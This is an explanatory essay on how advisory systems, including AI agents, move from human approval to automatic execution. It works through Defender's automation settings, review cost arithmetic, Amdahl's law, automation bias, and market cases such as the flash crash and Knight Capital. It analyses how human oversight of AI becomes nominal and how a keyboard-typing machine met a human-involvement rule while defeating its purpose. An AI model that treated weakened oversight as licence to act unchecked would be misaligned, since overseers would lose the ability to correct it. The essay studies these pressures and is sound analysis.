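# How advisory AI systems come to act on their own under speed and cost pressure

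## Advice, approval and execution, and when human review becomes the bottleneck

An advisory system is a computer system whose output has no effect until a person decides to act on it. Many systems that began this way later moved to automated execution, in which the output takes effect without a person deciding on each case. Stock exchanges, card issuers, advertising platforms and social media companies have made this change for at least part of their work, usually because waiting for a person to decide was too slow or too expensive. Companies that use AI agents now face the same choice. These agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

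Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software that organisations install on their computers, is a small, well-documented example of the change from advising to acting. When the software raises an alert, it inspects the machine, labels what it finds as malicious, suspicious or clean, and prepares an action to remove or contain the malicious files. Under the original default setting, "Semi", the customer's security staff had to approve the action. Under "Full", the action goes ahead at once. New customers started on "Full" from 16 August 2020, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's product blog, announced that customers who had opted into preview features would move to "Full" on 16 February 2021.

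The stated reason was delay. Customers on "Semi" stayed at high risk because proposed clean-ups sat unapproved, while customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. That figure comes from the vendor, compares customers who may have differed in other ways, and leaves out harmless files that the software removed by mistake. israelcohen also credits better detection and a new option to undo an action, so delay was not the only reason. Still, the February 2021 step changed the default setting and needed no new detection model.

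Microsoft has since gone further. Its *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) announced that from September 2026 staff could no longer start these investigations by hand, because detection and response now run automatically inside the antivirus product. The approval settings seem to have remained. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Everywan, still found them in the documentation the day before the change took effect.

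### Four arrangements

The arrangements differ in who carries out the action and in what follows if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the system does | If the person does nothing | In malware clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Informs or recommends | Nothing happens | A report lists infected files and staff delete them |
| Per-action approval | Proposes each action and carries it out once a person accepts it | Nothing happens | The "Semi" setting |
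| Supervised execution | Acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it | The action stands | "Full", with staff who read the log and undo mistakes |
| Unsupervised execution | Acts by itself and nobody watches | The action stands | "Full", with a log that nobody opens |

The last two rows describe the same software on the same setting, and only the staffing differs. An organisation can therefore slide from supervised to unsupervised execution without deciding to.

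Advice and per-action approval look alike to the reviewer, but the systems are built differently. A system that waits for approval already has the permissions it needs to act, so changing one setting lets it act without review. If the system only gives advice, someone must first connect its recommendations to the machinery that would carry them out.

Airbus built a link between the autopilot and the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a Resolution Advisory such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots traditionally fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which crews responded correctly in only 58.7% of cases. In 29.8% they changed course but missed the target, and in the remaining 11.5% they did nothing or overreacted, sometimes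 in the opposite direction. *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, names a link between TCAS and the autopilot as a solution.

In Airbus's version, the autopilot flies the advisory while the crew monitors it and can take over. Airbus (2023) traces the idea to the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, which killed 71 people after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, asks that pilots still be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand in any such system. In Airbus's own analysis of A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. The new function is an autopilot mode, so TCAS issues its advisories as before, but the autopilot now follows them unless the crew intervenes.

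The default when nobody responds also matters. In Defender, a clean-up that nobody approves lapses after seven days, as if staff had rejected it. Google does the opposite with some of its suggestions for text advertisements. Those marked "auto-apply" start running after seven days if the advertiser takes no action. For an advertiser too busy to review them, this is execution with a week's notice, even though the screen presents a suggestion to accept or dismiss.

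Changing a default moves all of a customer's cases between human review and automatic action at once, while changing a threshold moves only those in a certain score range. A threshold is the score above which a system blocks, removes or declines a case, or sends it to a person. In a hypothetical example, a system scores cases from 0 to 100. Each day it blocks the 50 that score above 99 and sends the 1,000 that score between 80 and 99 to staff. If a manager lowers the blocking threshold from 99 to 90, and 600 of the 1,000 score above 90, the system blocks 650 cases a day without review and staff see 400, although the model hasn't changed.

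The first cases to leave human review are fairly predictable. Microsoft's intermediate settings let Defender clean temporary folders by itself but require approval for files in the operating system's own folders. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for how much autonomy to allow: how serious an error would be, how reversible it is, how urgent the action is, how easily somebody can verify it, and whether an adversary is trying to fool the system. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends much the same for AI agents, with routine work running freely inside declared limits and a person at chosen checkpoints. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes the boundary of human review a setting that somebody can change later.

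### A short window, a large volume and an unreviewed rival

Three separate pressures push organisations towards execution, and they call for different remedies.

The decision window is the time within which a decision must be made to have any effect. If it is shorter than human reaction time, hiring more reviewers does not help, because a hundred people react no faster than one. Ghanem recounts a 2016 tournament staged by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which machines found, exploited and patched software flaws in seconds without human involvement. Collision advisories are a milder case, since crews can react in time but often react wrongly. Defender is milder still, since approving a clean-up might take a minute, which may well be soon enough to stop the malware, but not if nobody looks at the screen all weekend.

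Whether volume is a problem depends on review capacity, the number of cases that the available people can examine properly in a given time. In an invented example, suppose 12,000 cases arrive every hour and each takes 30 seconds to review. That makes 360,000 seconds of work per hour, or 100 people working without pause. Round-the-clock cover takes 16,800 hours of work a week, or 420 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holidays. If arrivals rise by 10% and staffing stays the same, the backlog grows by 1,200 cases an hour, and after ten hours a new case waits an hour for review. Even a small excess of volume, if it lasts, will therefore eventually delay reviews past the decision window.

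The volume of AI output will probably become a problem for human reviewers before its difficulty does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the quantity threatens to overwhelm reviewers well before the output becomes too advanced for people to understand, which safety researchers had long worried about.

An organisation could simply pay for the reviewers. Whether it should depends on what they save. At 60 dollars an hour, a 30-second review costs 0.50 dollars. Let $p$ be the share of cases that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $H$ the cost of one harm in dollars. Review then pays for itself when

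$$p \times c \times H > 0.50$$

If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful cases, review that costs 0.50 dollars a case breaks even when each harm costs 1,000 dollars. When a harm costs 200 dollars, review prevents an average of 0.10 dollars in losses per case, so the organisation loses money on it. When a harm costs 2,000 dollars, review prevents 1.00 dollar in losses per case and is worth having.

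A better model raises that point, which weakens the case for review. If only 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a harm must cost 10,000 dollars before reviewing every case pays for itself. Who bears the loss also matters. If a harm costs 2,000 dollars in total but the company bears only 200, the company has a reason to drop a review that is worth keeping when everyone's losses are counted.

Reviewing only some cases often works better than reviewing all or none. Suppose the system's scores identify the 5% of cases that contain 80% of the harms. In that group, 16 cases in 1,000 are harmful, and review saves 1.60 dollars a case even if each harm costs only 200 dollars. This is why organisations more often raise the threshold for review than dismiss the review team.

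The sum is crude because it ignores the delay that review causes and the good cases that reviewers wrongly stop, both of which count against review. It also ignores what people learn by deciding cases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly to maintain the skills that oversight needs.

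A rival that has dropped review puts pressure on other companies to do the same, even when the calculation favours keeping it. In the example of the 2,000-dollar harm, the rival spends 0.50 dollars less on every case and answers sooner. If it passes on the saving, customers see the lower price and faster answers immediately, while the extra harms are rare and may come much later. A company that earns 0.30 dollars a case cannot match a price cut of 0.50 dollars and keep paying its reviewers.

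The strength of this pressure depends on who pays for the harms and when. If a rival paid promptly for all the harms it caused, it would end up $0.50 a case worse off than the careful company, and the pressure would fade. A rule that binds both companies also removes the pressure, but it does not lengthen a decision window of a few milliseconds or supply the 420 reviewers.

### Amdahl's law

An approval step also becomes more costly when everything around it speeds up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $N$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

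$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

However large $N$ grows, this factor never exceeds $1/(1-p)$. The step that does not speed up limits the whole.

If approval takes two hours of a ten-hour job, it accounts for 20% of the time. When everything else becomes ten times faster, the other eight hours shrink to 0.8 and the job takes 2.8 hours. The whole job is then about 3.6 times faster, and approval accounts for 71% of the time. When everything else becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 2.08 hours and approval accounts for 96% of it. As long as approval takes two hours, the job cannot become more than five times faster.

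The speed-up makes it more tempting to remove approval, even though review still takes two hours. Before the speed-up, removing approval would have cut the job from ten hours to eight, making it 1.25 times as fast. After the tenfold speed-up, it cuts the job from 2.8 hours to 0.8, making it 3.5 times as fast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the AI developer Anthropic as expecting that if its staff cannot read code as fast as its model Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

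An organisation can partly get around the bottleneck by running many jobs side by side while each waits for approval. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law of 1988, under which extra machines are used to take on more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. But if every job still needs a person to approve it, more jobs mean more reviews, and the organisation is again short of review capacity.

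### Why approval dulls, and why the reviewer stays

The break-even calculation assumed that reviewers catch half of the harmful cases, but that share tends to fall with repetition. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case takes eight hours and twenty minutes to review 1,000, so at the rate assumed above, they see about one harmful case per shift. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 999 times in 1,000, and on an ordinary day there would be almost no sign that anything was wrong.

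Reid and colleagues describe how human review deteriorates. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, leads reviewers to stop forming their own understanding of the task. Decision fatigue from repeated requests then makes approval reflexive, and over time people may lose the skill to judge the output at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds anchoring bias, in which people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before reaching their own.

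Ghanem gives the loss of independence an exact form. Let $b$ be the probability that the system errs on a given case and $t$ the probability that the reviewer misses the error. Across all cases, the share in which an error escapes both is

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Multiplying the two average rates is correct only if the covariance is zero. The covariance is positive when the system and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases, and a reviewer who reads the system's verdict first no longer judges independently of it.

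An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half of the cases are easy, and on these the system errs 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors. On the hard half, the system errs 19% of the time and the reviewer misses 90% of the errors. Errors therefore escape in 8.6% of cases, not the 5% obtained by multiplying the average error rate of 10% by the average miss rate of 50%. The reviewer catches only about one in seven of the system's errors, which raises the break-even harm from 1,000 dollars to roughly 3,600.

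It is less certain how far all this holds in ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either uses controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The direction of the effect seems secure, but organisations have to measure how large it is in their own workplaces.

Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the approval queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and tracking how long they spend on each request. They would also set a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation must slow the system, pause some of its agents or add staff. The remedy is sound, but it sacrifices some of the speed that the organisation wanted from automation.

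Reviewers can keep approving decisions after they have stopped properly checking them, and the log records both kinds of approval in the same way. A two-second click costs about 0.03 dollars, against 0.50 for a proper look, and still puts a human name on the decision. That may satisfy a law or a contract, and it provides someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which uses her phrase, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, provided that outsiders can add material cheaply, capacity grows slowly, and the blame for errors falls on reviewers or the organisation that deploys the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same strain in legal responsibility, which is already present when one person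 oversees one AI agent and becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents.

### Transformative AI and the advice-only limit

An advice-only limit allows an AI system to inform or recommend but not to carry out actions. Read strictly, the limit rules out even per-action approval, because the system still carries out each action once a person accepts it. A looser reading would allow per-action approval, but changing one setting would then let the system act without it.

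With transformative AI, a single bad action could cost vastly more than 2,000 dollars, which strengthens the case for a human check. But as the rest of the work gets faster, waiting for that check takes up a larger share of each job, so a developer gains more by removing it.

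## Stock markets to 2007: from a ban on machine quotes to a preference for them

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), an order traditionally passed through several people's hands before it became a trade. Keith and Grody describe the process in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*. The order arrived by telephone or on a printer at a booth at the edge of the floor, and a floor broker carried it to the post where that company's shares traded. Other brokers waited there, along with the specialist, a dealer whom the exchange had put in charge of trading in those shares. The floor broker could trade with one of them or leave the order for the specialist to fill later. An exchange employee overheard the price, marked it on a card and fed the card into a reader.

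The specialist ran the auction and had to buy or sell for his own account when nobody else offered a reasonable price. Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, describe one at work in 2003. When a broker brought a large buy order, the specialist told him it was "a little heavy", meaning many other buyers were already waiting, so the broker could come back at a better moment. An auction could take up to 30 seconds. A computer could have matched the orders much faster, but the specialist also used the time to calm the crowd and look for someone to take the other side.

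The first successful order system, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), replaced the broker's walk across the floor but left trading decisions to the specialist, who still executed every trade by hand. It started in 1976 with orders for 100 shares (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*). DOT delivered each order to the specialist's post electronically and printed it on a card. After the trade, the specialist marked the card and the computer sent the report back.

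More ambitious plans had failed, including one for brokers to plug battery-powered terminals into the trading posts. Around that time, a leading firm's head broker tore up his order forms in the middle of the floor just because somebody had changed their shading. Keith and Grody say DOT succeeded because it was modest. Its cards looked like the old order tickets, and the system was useful even if only some specialists adopted it.

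Dealers in shares outside the exchanges had no trading floor. They worked by telephone from printed price lists that were out of date by the time they arrived, according to the SEC Historical Society. (The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, regulates US stock markets.) In February 1971 the dealers' association, NASD, launched Nasdaq, an advisory system that showed the dealers' prices on screens while people made the trades. In 1984 the Small Order Execution System, or SOES, went further by executing orders of fewer than 1,000 shares electronically, at first in 25 companies.

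Participation in SOES was voluntary, and many dealers pulled out during the crash of October 1987. Some also stopped answering the telephone. Part of the problem was a shortage of review capacity, as orders were arriving faster than people could handle them. But dealers were probably also reluctant to answer, since anyone who bought in a falling market was likely to lose money. In 1988 an improved SOES became compulsory for all Nasdaq market makers, the dealers who continually post prices at which they will buy and sell, so they could no longer decline small orders by ignoring the phone.

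Compulsory execution let day traders known as "SOES bandits" make money by trading at a posted price before a slow dealer had updated it. An obvious defence was to let a computer update the prices, but NASD's rules largely forbade that.

### The keyboard rule

In 1987 Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born trader and programmer, ran into another Nasdaq rule about human involvement. He told the story to David Kestenbaum of the US broadcaster NPR. In the 1970s Peterffy had worked out how to calculate the value of options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. At that stage he used the computer only for advice, carrying binders of printouts to the trading floor to guide his trades.

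A decade later, his engineers cut into the wiring of a Nasdaq terminal and connected it to their own computer, which began to trade by itself. A Nasdaq official came to see how one terminal could produce so many trades. He later called to say that the rulebook required all orders to come through the keyboard, and gave the firm a week to comply.

The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, a written version of the NPR story, the machine satisfied the rules and typed so fast on busy days that it sounded like a machine gun. In the 1990s exchanges began to let traders connect their computers directly.

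All of this rests on Peterffy's own account, which flatters him. Still, it illustrates a weakness in the rule, which required a form of human involvement, typing, without stating its purpose. If Nasdaq wanted a person to consider each order, the machine obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose. But the machine was a good solution if Nasdaq only wanted to stop customers from cutting into its equipment.

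A rule requiring a named person to decide on each order would have been harder to satisfy with rubber fingers. It would also have been harder to enforce, because an inspector can see whether someone is using a keyboard but not whether they are making a decision.

### NASD's ban on computer-generated quotes

The stated purpose of NASD's ban on computer-generated quotes had little to do with judgement. A quote is the pair of prices that a market maker posts, a bid at which it will buy and a higher offer at which it will sell. A market maker that had to post quotes but did not want to trade could program a computer to keep its prices slightly worse than the best in the market, adjusting them whenever the best price moved.

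NASD's *SEC Approves Changes To Third Market Trading Rules*, a 1998 notice to members, justifies the ban by citing the load that such programs placed on Nasdaq's systems. The programs generated new quotes "without any cognizable human intervention". If, hypothetically, 20 dealers ran them on the same share, each change in the best price would set off 20 more messages, none of which would offer anyone a better deal.

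In 1996 the SEC widened the duty to quote prices continuously to cover any dealer handling more than 1% of the trading in an exchange-listed share. This made the ban more burdensome, because dealers had more quotes to maintain and could not use machines to do it. The SEC warned that the ban could put them at a competitive disadvantage and urged NASD to permit machine quotes that contributed something to the market.

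The rules that the 1998 notice describes took effect on 22 December 1997. A computer could now update a dealer's quote in five situations:

- after the dealer's own trade in that share
- when a person had made an entry that the firm's system then passed on
- to reflect a customer's limit order, which sets the worst price the customer will accept
- to give a customer's order the chance of a better price
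- to match or improve the best price in the market, or to add to the number of shares available at it.

In NASD's example, if a competitor had the best offer at $20¼, a program could lower the dealer's own offer to match it. If the competitor then raised its offer to $20⅜, the program could not follow. Broadly, a program could improve a dealer's quote by itself, but a person had to decide to make the quote less competitive.

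The relaxation applied only to exchange-listed shares that dealers traded off the exchange, and among those only to older listings, broadly companies already on an exchange in April 1979. NASD kept its separate ban for Nasdaq-listed shares.

The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to Computer Generated Quoting* (2004) ended the remaining restrictions for exchange-listed shares. The proposal had drawn no comments. The main reason for the change was that Nasdaq could now request more system capacity and pay for it. The SEC also expected automated quotes to be more accurate and informative, and to help dealers meet their quoting duties efficiently. Repeal would reduce "any competitive disadvantage" that the ban had created, since other markets were already automating. An exemption had allowed Nasdaq dealers to use such quotes in some circumstances for nearly four years, and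 the SEC knew of no resulting harm.

NASD had required human intervention mainly to limit message traffic, and that reason disappeared once Nasdaq could buy more capacity. Competition also contributed to the repeal, since the SEC raised the issue of competitive disadvantage in both 1996 and 2004. But a ban meant to protect human judgement would not have lost its purpose when capacity grew, so the repeal is weaker evidence about how such a ban would fare.

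### Why dealers resisted automation

By 2002 Peterffy's company was an electronic broker, and he was complaining that exchanges automated too little. In *Why Haven’t Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution*, a paper for SEC hearings, Peterffy and Battan (2002) argue that dealers made money from the delays in manual trading. Dealers saw orders before others did and could sometimes take up to 90 seconds to decide whether to trade. Even a few seconds could generate substantial profits.

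The system that linked the exchanges let specialists profit from delay. One exchange could send another a firm commitment to trade at the recipient's displayed price, and the recipient had up to two minutes to accept. Suppose a specialist receives a commitment to buy at $20.00. If the share falls to $19.95, he accepts and sells at 5 cents above the market. If it rises to $20.05, he declines and loses nothing. When both moves are equally likely, the right to wait is worth an average of 2.5 cents a share. An automatic system would have removed this advantage by filling the order before the price moved.

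To automate fully, dealers would therefore have to "spend money in order to lose money". Peterffy and Battan put this down partly to customer-protection rules and the move to pricing shares in cents, as well as greed. These changes had made it hard for dealers to earn a living openly, so dealers relied on delay to pay for their duty to keep the market going. Some options exchanges prohibited customers from generating and sending orders electronically. The paper suggested rewarding dealers openly for providing a market, while letting new electronic markets force the older ones to automate.

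Peterffy and Battan's firm stood to gain from that remedy, but other evidence points the same way. Keith and Grody note that NYSE management had to persuade the people whose work it wanted to automate, because they were often wealthy and independent and might sit on the exchange's board. Beunza and Millo report that specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle accusations that included trading ahead of customers' orders, although a judge later reversed the convictions of leading specialists.

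This resistance slowed automation considerably, but it had little to do with the quality of human decisions. The organisation in the earlier break-even calculation paid for review and gained only when reviewers prevented a loss, whereas floor dealers profited from the delay itself, partly at customers' expense. Customers who paid for the delay had little reason to help the dealers defend their income.

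### Regulation NMS

The NYSE still had a market share above 80% in 2003, although electronic markets had been competing with it since the 1990s. A 1978 agreement between the exchanges partly protected its trading floor. Under the agreement, each market was supposed to avoid "trade-throughs", trades at a worse price than another market was displaying. The agreement treated all displayed prices alike, whether a computer could trade at them immediately or a specialist had to respond. An electronic market might therefore have to wait for the floor to respond, and the price on its own system could disappear in the meantime.

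The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) introduced a stricter rule against trade-throughs, but the rule protected only automated quotes. A quote counted as automated if others could trade at it immediately, without a person having to respond.

Suppose a customer sends an order for 100 shares to an electronic market that offers them at $20.01, while another market displays an offer at $20.00. If the $20.00 offer is automated, the electronic market must have procedures to prevent a sale at $20.01. It can match the lower price or send the order to the other market. If a person has to accept the trade at $20.00, that offer isn't protected, and the electronic market may sell at $20.01. The customer then pays one dollar more in total but gets the shares immediately.

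The regulation made further exceptions for markets that were responding too slowly and for prices that had been on display for less than a second. The SEC also stopped paying markets a share of price-data revenue for their manual quotes. The regulation still allowed trading by hand, but a market that relied on it would lose orders and income.

The SEC aimed to protect investors who displayed good prices. Its staff had found that about 1 trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best on display. The SEC also said it would favour long-term investors over short-term traders when their interests conflicted. It came to prefer machine quotes because it wanted markets to respect each other's prices but did not think a fast market should have to wait for a slow one. It put the typical times at 1 second for a fast market and 15 seconds for a slow one.

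Accounts differ on how much the regulation drove the NYSE to automate. Beunza and Millo conclude from their interviews that the exchange did so out of legal necessity, not because matching software had become fast and cheap. Hendershott and Moulton list three reasons the exchange gave: customers wanted a choice between speed and the auction, trading volume was growing, and the new rule protected only fast markets. The law probably determined the timing, since the NYSE's position was still strong in 2003, but rising volume would have strained the floor anyway.

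### The Hybrid Market

The NYSE had offered automatic execution since 2000, but only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares, and only if the customer asked for it. Its Hybrid Market, introduced in stages between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007, made automatic execution the default and raised the maximum order size to a million shares. Specialists still ran the opening and closing auctions, and trading returned to them whenever a price moved too far too quickly, but this seldom happened. Just after the introduction, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time.

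Hendershott and Moulton used the change to measure how automation affected the market. They paired each of 500 NYSE shares with a Nasdaq share of similar price and company value, and compared the 20 days before each NYSE share switched with the 20 days after. The pairing mattered because most of the NYSE shares switched in December 2006, and anything else that affected the whole market then should have moved the Nasdaq shares too.

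Trading became much faster. The average execution time fell from about seven seconds to two for the largest fifth of companies, and from 37 seconds to 16 for the smallest fifth. These figures include some orders with a price limit. The published version of the study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), reports that the time for market orders, which accept the best price available, fell from 10 seconds to less than one. In the month around the switch, the floor's share of NYSE trading volume dropped from 15% to 11%.

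Trading also became slightly more expensive. The study measured the cost by the effective spread. If a customer buys at price $P$ when the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is $M$, the effective spread is

$$\frac{2(P-M)}{M}$$

This is roughly the cost of buying a share and selling it again, as a proportion of its price. For all but the smallest fifth of companies, it rose by 0.0053 percentage points relative to the matched Nasdaq shares. That is an increase of almost 10%, but only about 53 cents on $10,000 worth of shares. The results for the smallest fifth were too noisy to show a clear change.

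Hendershott and Moulton's explanation is that floor traders had cooperated. Because they met every day, a broker who used private information against the others could expect worse treatment next time. Anonymous electronic traders faced no such penalty, so anyone posting a price ran a greater risk of trading with somebody better informed and asked for a wider margin. Before the change, trades purely between people on the floor moved prices less than purely electronic trades did, but afterwards the floor trades moved prices more. That fits a breakdown of cooperation, though Hendershott and Moulton inferred it from prices rather than by observing the traders.

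The results on price efficiency are less settled. The 2007 draft found no evidence of a change, whereas the published version found that automation made prices less noisy and more efficient. The published result deserves more weight, but the difference between the versions suggests that it is more sensitive to the method of measurement than the findings on speed and spreads are.

Automation can also narrow spreads. In early 2003 the NYSE began replacing the quotes that specialists updated by hand with automatic ones. Hendershott found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* that spreads then narrowed, especially for large companies, which made trading cheaper. The wider use of automatic execution at the same exchange less than four years later made trading slightly more expensive.

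Whether the Hybrid Market was an improvement depends on the customer. A fund that splits a large order into hundreds of small ones gains a lot from speed, but somebody buying 100 shares for their retirement hardly notices the nine seconds saved and still pays the wider spread. Hendershott and Moulton think that small investors, who were among the people the SEC had set out to protect, may have ended up worse off.

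The Hybrid Market did not restore the NYSE's position either. Its systems took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while rivals' systems took about ten. Specialists could not hold an auction while a computer was trading the same shares, and one complained to Beunza and Millo that "the order walks away from you". The exchange's market share fell from 83% in 2003 to 27% in 2009.

In November 2008 the NYSE confined manual auctions to the opening, the close and unusual situations such as sharp price moves, an arrangement that the crash of May 2010 tested. For the rest of the day, specialists traded through their own algorithms. In 2009 Beunza and Millo watched a specialist who stood in front of six screens. His program bought whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price, a judgement he used to make by instinct. No broker came to his post during the hour they spent with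 him.

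## Stock markets since 2010: accidents at machine speed and the controls that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the "flash crash" to an already nervous market and one large automated order.

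At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. People at the company decided to sell, but left the individual orders to an algorithm. Its target for each minute depended only on $V$, the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the minute before:

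$$\text{contracts to sell in minute } t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

The formula contains no price and no time limit. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If nervous buyers then resell what they just bought and volume doubles to 20,000, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts.

Something close to this happened:

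- **2:32:** The algorithm starts selling. Early buyers include high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long.
- **2:41:** High-frequency traders begin selling what they have bought. Volume rises and the algorithm speeds up.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with each other, and end up holding only about 200 more.
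- **2:45:28:** The E-mini has lost more than 5% in under five minutes. The futures exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes, the price steadies and a recovery soon begins.
- **2:51:** The algorithm finishes its order, having sold throughout the early part of the recovery.

IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, but the exchange executed none of them. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. A person could hardly reconsider a strategy in that time, so the first buyers to return were probably programs too.

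The pause applied only to futures. In the share market, many firms' programs had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was going on. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. As buyers withdrew, sell orders reached placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, some a cent or less. By 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades had taken place at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

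The New York Stock Exchange had kept manual trading for such sharp moves, and it slowed trading in many shares. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares. They did not have to wait for the NYSE's floor, because Regulation NMS protected only automated quotes.

CME Group objected to the report's emphasis on the large order, which it called legitimate hedging and put at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. CME had an interest in protecting its market's reputation, and comparing an order that took about 20 minutes with a whole day's volume is misleading. According to the CFTC and SEC, the company that placed the order had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

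### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million in one morning because a technician had missed one of eight servers during a software update (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers so that its customers could join a new NYSE programme. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and had not retested the function. One of the router's eight servers still held Power Peg, which would now keep buying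 or selling indefinitely, and the new orders carried the setting that switched it on.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The share prices of 37 companies moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

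Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but speed only partly explains Knight's loss. From 8:01, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. For nearly an hour and a half, reading one e-mail and understanding it correctly could have prevented the loss.

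After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits it was supposed to help them watch, and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One of their attempted repairs removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to send faulty orders too.

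This was supervised execution, but the supervisors tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. They could have disconnected the router without understanding Power Peg. But Knight had no procedure for when technicians should do that, and disconnecting a system that handled at least 1% of US share trading would be expensive if they guessed wrong.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup error began with a trader in London who approved the trade twice. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One of the usual tools was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

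The trader checked the total in a field that normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked like the expected sale of 58 million dollars. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for "hard" blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were for "soft" blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once, without scrolling, by clicking "Override soft warnings". The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority adds that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. That warning could not show the total because of the missing price. The trader overrode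 the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

Automatic controls did much more to contain the error. Hard blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion, and the trading algorithm later suspended another $163 billion, together about 93% of the original basket. The algorithm was also designed to spread the sale over the day, which left time to notice the mistake. Even so, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the rest. A broad European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

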